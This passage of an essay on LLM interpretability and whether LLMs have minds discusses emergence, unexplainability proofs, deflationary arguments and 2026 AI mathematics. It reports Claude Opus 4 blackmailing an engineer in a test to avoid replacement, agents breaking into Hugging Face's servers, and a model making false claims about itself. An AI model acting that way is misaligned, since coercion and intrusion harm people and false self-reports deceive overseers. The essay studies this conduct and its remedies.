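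That explains some of the jumps but doesn't make abilities easy to forecast. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed earlier data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

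Broader measures are more regular. METR's time horizons have grown at a fairly steady rate, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected much more capable agents by now. But a forecaster who knows that horizons will double still doesn't know which problems an agent will solve, and Metaculus forecasters were wrong by years about the Riemann hypothesis. All of these forecasts came from trends or human judgement rather than from knowledge of how a network works.

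### What a mechanism can reveal in advance

Nanda and colleagues' adding network shows how knowing a mechanism could help. For a long time, the network got the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong. Then, after roughly 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose quickly to almost 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, so they could track how it developed. They measured the network's loss when it could use only the five important frequencies, and again when it could use everything except those. Both measures changed steadily before the test scores jumped. The network had first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers. The scores jumped only at the end, when a training rule that shrinks unneeded weights removed those answers. Someone who saw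 only the test scores would have thought the ability had appeared suddenly.

But they could compute these measures only because they had already learned from the finished network which five frequencies to look for, so they explained the jump in hindsight. To forecast a jump in a new LLM, researchers would need to recognise a partly formed mechanism for a skill that no model has yet shown.

This is partly a limit of the method. A mechanistic explanation describes a particular trained network, so it can't be used to predict what a network will do before it is trained. It could, however, reveal an untested ability in a model that has already been trained. Lindsey and colleagues found a modest example while examining texts that activated Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. One was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes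 and the latest had begun at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. The researchers had not set out to test whether Haiku could complete such a table.

The prediction claim is also largely true, since researchers have mostly observed LLMs' important abilities first and looked for mechanisms later. But trends gave some warning of these abilities, and this history doesn't show that new ones will always be surprising.

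### Cheng's argument that rules cannot capture valuable capabilities

Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who said in October 2024 that "for fundamental reasons" he didn't expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside them, beyond some interesting clues. He puts more hope in AI systems that reach their answers through parts that people can interpret.

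Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people can fully explain an LLM.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules completely describes what it does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the LLM does, which contradicts the supposition.

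Expert systems were a leading form of AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as "if this, then that" rules. The systems worked in some narrow fields but never became generally capable. In Cheng's view, they captured only the shallowest part of what experts know.

The fourth step is true of the expert systems that people built, but the proof requires it to be true of every set of rules anyone could write, including rules that researchers might derive by studying a trained network. The failure of the 1980s systems shows that interviewing experts is a poor way to get good rules, but good rules may still exist. For example, Nanda and colleagues analysed a network's weights and found a human-readable formula for modular addition that describes almost everything the network does.

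In one sense, the weights of any LLM and the instructions for multiplying them are already a complete set of rules for it. Anyone can read each line, and the set is exactly as capable as the LLM, so the fourth step is false for this set. Cheng would presumably answer that no human can take in billions of numbers. But then "human-readable" has to mean something like "short enough to grasp", and the proof still has to show that no short set of rules will do.

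Cheng also uses the story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox with perfect skill in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, to argue that such rules are impossible. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed before. Cheng first allows that a thick enough manual could describe all this in theory, though never in practice, but later says that this is impossible even in principle, because separate rules can't capture variables that continuously affect one another.

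The later statement is too strong. In a solar system, every planet continuously affects the motion of every other, and Newton's law of gravity describes this in one line, though it may be hard to calculate what follows from the law. Cheng's earlier statement, which treats length as the obstacle, is more plausible.

Even a sound proof wouldn't support the paper's title. It would show that rules miss some of what LLMs can do, but not that they miss all the valuable capabilities or that everything they miss is valuable.

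Cheng also argues that AI can't do the explaining for us. He thinks Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents an LLM from fully explaining itself, and that if a larger system explained it, we would then have to explain the larger system. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove, and it doesn't stop a system from containing a full description of itself. Programmers have long written short programs that print their own complete code. We also don't need to understand the larger system if we can test its explanation on the model it is about.

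### The complexity-gap theorem

Cheng cites a mathematical result that has a firmer basis than his own proof. It comes from Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, who treats both a model and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs. The complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's complexity-gap theorem says that if g is an explanation of f and

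K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a fixed constant, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

The theorem is correct and follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. If g gave the same output as f for every input, the two would be the same function. The short program for g would then also compute f, so f could not be as complex as assumed.

The theorem rules out a perfect explanation that is much simpler than the model. However, the "at least one input" on which a simpler explanation fails may be a single strange prompt that nobody will ever type. The theorem also doesn't establish how complex any particular LLM is. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-32B takes up 64 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 64,000 long books. That is an upper limit on its complexity. The shortest program that does the same thing could be much smaller, and there is no general method for finding its length.

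Rao has stronger results for some kinds of function, including one for functions whose outputs are random. He states that any explanation even slightly shorter than a full list of the outputs will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This can't be right as stated, because an explanation that listed 90% of the outputs and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about 5% of inputs. His calculation does work for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the full list. But LLMs are far from random functions, since developers train them on text full of patterns.

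Another result concerns smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually as the inputs change. Rao shows that we can always approximate one by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and listing one value for each. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 cells and ten inputs need ten billion. These counts give the length of one kind of description that always works, but many functions have much shorter ones. For example, the average of ten numbers is a smooth function of ten inputs, and we can explain it as their sum divided by ten.

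Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it has to be accurate only for a limited range of inputs. Most explanations that people want from interpretability are of this kind. For example, a company that wants to know why its model refuses harmless medical questions doesn't need to know how the model writes sonnets.

If the in-principle claim means that no short explanation can match an LLM on every possible input, it is very probably true, but few people were hoping for such an explanation. If it means that no explanation of usable size can cover the behaviour that matters to us, neither Cheng nor Rao has shown it. The work on modular multiplication is a reason for caution about this second reading, because the networks seemed to have no simple explanation until someone found one.

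### Why a missing explanation is not evidence of a mind

People sometimes move from "nobody can explain how it does that" to "it must really understand". Bayes' rule shows what that inference would need. The lack of an explanation favours the view that a system has a mind only if

P(unexplained | mind) > P(unexplained | no mind).

Almost all large trained networks are unexplained, whatever they do. For years researchers couldn't say what one neuron in InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, was for, and nobody took this as a sign that the network had a mind. If a large network is about as likely to be unexplained whether or not it has a mind, the lack of an explanation is very little evidence that it has one.

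The better evidence comes from what researchers have explained. They have reason to say that Haiku plans its rhymes because they found the planned word at the line break, changed it, and saw the rest of the line change. Similar experiments support the claim that the Othello network represents the board. Before those experiments, a sceptic could reasonably say that the models were only producing plausible next tokens, and pointing out that nobody knew how they did it would not have answered the objection.

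## The argument that engineering explanations suffice

A complete explanation of an AI system's behavior might be evidence that it has no mind, even if a missing explanation is not evidence that it has one. Many people think our explanations of LLMs are already complete enough. In their view, training and design account for everything LLMs do, so we don't need to appeal to understanding.

### The white box

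In a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, disputed the claim that nobody understands how large AI models work. Deep learning, she wrote, is "a complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box". Hill asks why people are puzzled that a network that recognises dogs has no obvious node for a wet nose or fur. She points out that past societies explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and that we wouldn't expect to find those in a network either. She thinks the mystery appears only when we try to force the results into familiar concepts.

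Later research partly supports her. Researchers have almost fully explained how one network adds by rotating numbers, and its method looks nothing like the way people add. But they have also found parts of networks that match human concepts, such as Claude's pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, accepts that nobody can trace how a network learned particular links between words, but thinks AI companies use this gap to make their products seem mysterious. "The black box is about statistics, not ethics," he writes. We don't know the details of a mathematical process, but he thinks there is no moral reasoning hidden inside it.

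Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that combine words by probability without reference to meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues quote their conclusion that a reader's sense of the implicit meaning "is an illusion" that comes from the reader's own understanding of language.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues give a more recent and careful version of this argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). They focus on abduction, which means inferring a likely cause from its effects, as when we see a wet lawn and conclude that it rained. An LLM asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may list several causes and pick the battery, as a mechanic would. Floridi and colleagues think the LLM has learned how people write such explanations and isn't working out what is wrong with the car.

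We can set out the argument behind these remarks in four steps:

1. Training and architecture fully explain what an LLM does.
2. Once we have a full explanation, mental states have nothing left to explain.
3. We should not posit things that have nothing to explain.
4. So we should not posit understanding, or any other mental state, in an LLM.

None of these writers puts the argument quite this way, and Hill doesn't deny that a machine could have a mind. The conclusion is weaker than "LLMs have no minds" because it concerns only whether we have reason to posit minds in them.

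### "Just an X"

Many people go from "LLMs predict text" to "LLMs just predict text" without supplying the argument in between. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) calls this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff compare training with evolution, as Scott Alexander does, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025). They argue that the sceptic's reasoning would make human beings "just next-child producers". They grant that the comparison is imperfect, partly because our ancestors' environment may have been richer than internet text.

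The four-step argument doesn't commit this fallacy, because one of its premises is that the explanation is complete. Whether the argument works depends on whether that premise is true and on what a complete explanation rules out.

### What a full explanation has to explain

A model's architecture and trained weights determine the probability of every token it produces, so in one sense the engineering explanation is already complete. We learn much less from the training data and objective, as the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3 on rare ciphers showed. Someone who knows only the objective can rarely predict which problems a model will solve.

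Cappelen and Dever raise a different problem by asking what the engineering explanation is supposed to explain. If the facts to be explained include that ChatGPT understands our questions and sometimes changes its mind, then a sceptic who explains them all has explained how ChatGPT understands, and hasn't shown that it doesn't. A sceptic who leaves these facts out has assumed that ChatGPT doesn't do these things, which was the point in dispute.

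Sceptics can escape this dilemma by describing the facts in words that both sides accept. Suppose worshippers report a weeping statue, and an engineer finds that moisture from warm air is condensing on the cold marble. She has explained why water runs down the statue's face, and nobody would accuse her of begging the question for leaving the weeping unexplained. Similarly, a sceptic can set out to explain why a model produced certain words and leave open whether it understood them.

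The engineer's explanation counts against weeping because condensation is a different source for the same water. If she had said only that the drops were water molecules obeying the laws of physics, the worshippers could have agreed with her, since the same is true of tears. So we need to know whether an engineering explanation of an LLM competes with a mental one or describes the same process at another level.

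### Whether the explanations compete

Grzankowski and colleagues hold that any such argument must show that the engineering explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second. "It's just matrix multiplication" seems to fail this test. The transistors in a pocket calculator fully explain the digits on its display, but the calculator is still adding. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes the same point with Marr's levels of analysis, which complement one another.

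Some philosophers have argued that levels of explanation compete. In 1968 Norman Malcolm imagined a man climbing a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof. If events in the man's nerves and muscles were enough to produce every movement, Malcolm argued, then his wish to get the hat had nothing to do with his climbing. Malcolm still didn't conclude that wishes do nothing, because he thought there was something absurd about asserting such a theory when asserting something is already acting with a purpose.

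Jaegwon Kim later gave the worry its standard form. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases, such as when two gunmen hit the same victim at the same moment. So if a mental state is separate from the physical state it depends on, it has no physical effects.

If this argument rules out understanding in Claude, it also rules it out in mathematicians, since their brains obey the laws of physics too. Few deflationists want that result. Grzankowski and colleagues cite Jerry Fodor, who wrote that if his wanting something isn't literally what makes him reach for it, then "it's the end of the world". Kim avoided the result for beliefs and desires by denying that they are separate from physical states, though he thought this didn't work for the felt quality of experience. He thought a belief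 is whatever state plays a certain part in producing behaviour, so if a brain state plays that part, the belief causes whatever the brain state causes. If a state inside an LLM played that part, the argument would fail against it for the same reason.

The higher-level explanation is sometimes the better one. Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that had learned to peck at anything red and pecked at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but "because the triangle was red" is a better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face mistakenly expected the scorer to check their methods. That expectation explains what they did across many transcripts, whereas a record of the matrix multiplications explains only one transcript at a time.

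Training explanations don't automatically compete with mental ones either. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of completing the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", which is both a next-token prediction task and a small exercise in logic. A network could learn to complete such sentences by memorising them or by learning to reason, and the training objective is compatible with both.

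### Better replies for deflationists

An engineering explanation can conflict with a mental one when the mental word implies a particular mechanism. People with aphantasia report having little or no mental imagery, but they do well on tests that most people solve by rotating a picture in their minds. We conclude that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Shevlin calls a concept like this "deep", because facts about the mechanism can show that it doesn't apply. He thinks belief is a "shallow" concept, which depends mostly on how a system behaves. When a mental description uses a deep concept, engineers can discover that it is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one is a modest example, since researchers traced the sum and found a different method.

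Shevlin also thinks that facts about training can weaken the evidence for a mental state, even when explanations at different levels don't compete. Suppose a parrot says "I'm hungry". If we learn that its owner taught it the phrase by repeating it all day, the words are no longer much evidence of hunger. The parrot may still be hungry, but we would need other evidence, such as an empty food bowl.

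Other deflationists argue that LLMs lack something that understanding requires. Grzankowski and colleagues call these exclusion arguments, and distinguish them from superfluity arguments, which hold that we don't need mental states to explain LLMs' behaviour. Bender and colleagues make an exclusion argument when they object that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Their argument doesn't depend on how well we can explain LLMs' output, but they do have to show what understanding requires and that LLMs lack it.

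Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the usual engineering facts about LLMs show that they lack minds. RLHF rewards outputs that people prefer, so it may well lead a model to represent what its readers want. LLMs have no bodies, but scientists disagree about whether a mind needs one.

### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

The premise that we should not posit what we don't need has a long history in the study of animals. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a rule that became known as Morgan's canon. Morgan had seen his terrier Tony discover by accident how to open a gate by lifting the latch with his head, and slowly get better at it. Once Tony had learned the trick, he looked as if he understood how latches work.

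Morgan's canon doesn't give deflationists enough support, because it compares one mental explanation with another and gives no reason to prefer an explanation with no mind in it. Morgan's dog Tony opened a gate without understanding its latch, but he did want to get out. In a later edition, Morgan added that the canon allows an explanation by a higher faculty if we already have independent evidence that the animal has that faculty.

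Simplicity also counts only when two explanations are otherwise equally good. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was responding to tiny movements that his questioners made without knowing it. This explanation was simpler than supposing that a horse could do arithmetic, but it was convincing because it correctly predicted that Hans would fail when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner.

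"It's only predicting the next token" makes no such prediction. Grzankowski and colleagues object that it fits any output whatever. If a model passes a test of theory of mind, it was predicting tokens, and if it fails a harder one, it was predicting tokens then too. In terms of probability,

P(matrix multiplication | understanding) = P(matrix multiplication | no understanding) = 1,

so learning that matrix multiplication produced an answer can't change our estimate of whether the model understood it. The hypothesis that the model has a theory of mind is riskier, because it implies that the model will pass other tests as well.

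This is a fair complaint about the slogan but not about engineering explanations in general. McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training objective that GPT-4 would decode probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones, a prediction that could have turned out to be wrong. When an engineering explanation predicts more than the mental one, we can prefer it for that reason, without appealing to simplicity.

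### A model's reports of its feelings

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's LLM LaMDA was conscious. Its replies to him had included claims that it was aware of its existence and felt happy or sad at times. The argument from engineering explanations shows why few if any experts agreed with him.

Here the training explanation does compete with the mental one. Even Grzankowski and colleagues, who reject most superfluity arguments, accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains in full how LLMs can produce similar descriptions. How much a report should change our minds depends on the ratio

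P(report | feelings) / P(report | no feelings).

When a person describes having feelings, that is strong evidence that they have them, because a creature that had no feelings and had never heard of them would be unlikely to describe them. An LLM without feelings would be almost as likely to describe them as one with feelings, because the training text is full of such descriptions. Suppose a model would report feelings in 90% of suitable conversations if it had them and in 85% if it didn't. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that it had feelings should raise that to about 10.5% after it reports them.

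LLMs also make claims about themselves that we know are false. Shevlin describes a trial in which Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small vending business in Anthropic's offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and offered to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

A developer can train a model to say that it has no feelings, and its denials then give us as little reason to change our minds as LaMDA's claims did. We would learn more from a model that had no access to descriptions of consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test along these lines, in which developers keep such material away from a system and see whether it raises the subject unprompted. The test would be very hard to run on an LLM, because the subject comes up almost everywhere in human writing.

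### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a test in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

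Salvaggio thinks we can explain the blackmail without crediting the model with a decision. The prompt contained a threat and a secret, and left the model only two options, to blackmail the engineer or accept being shut down. He thinks the model simply continued the drama. In another of Anthropic's tests, researchers told Claude to "act boldly in service of your values", and it wrote emails exposing fraud in an invented drug trial. Salvaggio thinks that in both cases the model responded to text by producing similar text, even though one act seems wicked and the other noble.

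Salvaggio is right that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic says it left the model no other way to avoid replacement because the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with the decision-makers. But if Opus 4 had accepted its replacement every time, Salvaggio could have said that this text also fit the scenario, since fiction contains many loyal machines. His explanation also wouldn't have led us to expect the preference for pleas, or the higher rate when the new system had different values.

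In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a more useful criticism of research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned to use 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers were delighted, but they hadn't recorded how often such combinations would turn up by chance.

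Herbert Terrace once hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for apes in the wild. When he reviewed recordings of Nim's lessons, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but used only "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you".

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including a reliance on striking anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, and scenarios that seem designed to produce bad behaviour. They argue that a blackmail scenario like Anthropic's is relatively weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model with contradictory instructions sometimes shuts down and sometimes doesn't. Researchers could give the model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to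 recommend. If its responses vary just as much, the variation over shutdown is no sign that it wants to survive. Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems can scheme, and they ask for better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

They also compare an LLM to an actor, who can play a gangster on stage without being inclined to hurt anyone at home. Shevlin sees a problem with using such comparisons to show that LLMs have no mental states. We explain a character's consistency by the actor's intentions, so if there is no actor, we need another explanation. He considers the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can be readable although nobody planned it. The game is a good analogy for a base model, whose tone and personality drift, but a much weaker one for a modern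 assistant with a stable character.

Anthropic's researchers later found a testable explanation of the blackmail in the model's training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or produced it as a side effect of teaching other skills. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it relied instead on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories.

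If that is right, a model should behave worse when the scenario gives it a name other than Claude, because the safety training was about Claude, and it did so in a related test about sabotaging research. Training on new stories about well-behaved AI systems should also reduce blackmail, even if the stories never mention it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on such stories and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

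Salvaggio was largely right about where the behaviour came from, but the idea that similar text produces similar text would not have led anyone to the best remedy. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training text also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with a twenty-eighth as much text.

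Someone who attributes values to Claude would expect these results, because a person who learns why blackmail is wrong can apply the reason to other situations. A deflationist can reply that a reason contains more information than an action alone, so a network can generalise further from it. The results fit both accounts, which may well describe the same process at two levels. Kutasov and colleagues combine the two in one sentence when they write that Claude "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story" and reverts to expectations from pretraining.

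According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this kind of test. A zero score doesn't mean the wider problem is gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

### The mathematics of 2026

Salvaggio also writes that "what appears most often in the dataset happens most often in the model's text". This is roughly right as a claim about averages, and GPT-4's trouble with improbable sentences supports it. But it doesn't fit two discoveries of 2026 if it is taken as an account of what LLMs can do.

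In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain but mathematically deep. Place n points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, each point has at most four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. Mathematicians could do somewhat better by rescaling the grid so that a carefully chosen longer distance became the unit. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this, so that the largest possible number of pairs is

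u(n) = n^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model found a way to arrange ever larger sets of points so that the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

OpenAI's announcement quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who found the answer surprising and said the construction used algebraic number theory "in an elegant and clever way". The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers called the solution a milestone in AI mathematics, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

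In July Levent Alpöge announced that, with Claude Fable, he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around a point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends points close to it to different places. The conjecture implied that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

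Fable's map has three inputs and three outputs, and its determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, its third output is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃,

and at (1, −3/2, 13/2) this comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the whole result with the proof assistant Isabelle.

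The map is easy to check but was hard to find. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that a map of this degree has to satisfy about 1,300 equations for its determinant to be constant. Such a map consists of three polynomials in three variables, each with 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. A blind search would also have been hopeless, because the coefficients in Fable's map are all whole numbers between −12 and 12, and there are about 10⁵⁰³ maps of that kind.

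Mathematicians have since explained much of why the example works. If a cubic polynomial is the product of three different linear factors L₁, L₂ and L₃, we can write it as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, as L₁ × L₂L₃, L₂ × L₁L₃ or L₃ × L₁L₂. So multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one can give the same cubic from three different pairs. Fable's map is a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication, written in other coordinates. The ingredients were familiar, but no text that Fable could have learned from presented them as a counterexample to the conjecture.

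Claude can also repeat outdated text about the same subject. Shortly after the discovery, Cook asked it whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open. Salvaggio's rule would lead us to expect this answer, but a mathematician who had missed the news would have said the same.

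Floridi and colleagues anticipated the objection that LLMs sometimes outperform people at reasoning. They replied that the models have seen many worked examples, and that occasional success is often "a sign of overfitting to common patterns". That reply can't explain how a model solved problems that had no published solution. Their claim that LLMs can suggest hypotheses but need people or other systems to verify them has held up better. In mathematics a proof checker can do the verifying, and that may be one reason progress there has been so fast.

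A deflationist should therefore explain these discoveries by reinforcement learning and search rather than by what is common in human writing. Reinforcement learning can strengthen methods that are rare in human writing, and the finished system can make many attempts and keep those that pass a check. This explanation does not refer to a mind, and the discoveries of 2026 give us no reason to reject it.

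But Tao's numbers show that search can explain only part of the result. There were so many possible maps that the attempts must have been very well chosen, and we would like to know how. Saying that reinforcement learning strengthened a good method explains where the method came from but not what it was. If the method involved representing the structure of the problem and working out the consequences, many people would call that understanding, and a deflationist would have to say what was missing. Outsiders can't easily investigate the unit distance result because, according to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of its model's reasoning, not the original output.

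### If the argument succeeded

Even if the argument succeeds, and we can fully explain every LLM in engineering terms and have no reason to attribute understanding to any of them, the systems would be just as powerful as before.

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. It put cash machines out of service and led an airline to cancel flights. The program was only 376 bytes long, and researchers soon understood every instruction in it. Slammer wasn't an actor, because it picked its targets at random, but it was powerful even though it was easy to explain.

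A system that selects its moves in pursuit of a goal can be just as easy to explain. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build tables that give the outcome of every chess position with up to seven pieces. Hardly anyone thinks a table understands chess, but a grandmaster in a lost position against a program with these tables will still lose. A grandmaster who ignores the program's threats because it only looks up its moves will lose sooner.

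An AI agent can have Slammer's reach and also choose its moves, as the tables do. Even if researchers had been able to explain every token that OpenAI's agents produced in July 2026, the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face's servers. If Claude Opus 4 had been connected to a real email account, its threat would have reached a real engineer, whether it was pursuing a plan or continuing a story. An agent's tools usually work even when it is only playing a role. As Hussain and colleagues put it, what affects the world is predominantly a system's behaviour.

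An explanation can make a system less dangerous if people can use it to change the system. Kutasov and colleagues could do this because their explanation of the blackmail identified what was missing from the training. "It's just matrix multiplication" could not have helped, since it was equally true of the model that blackmailed people and of the models that stopped.
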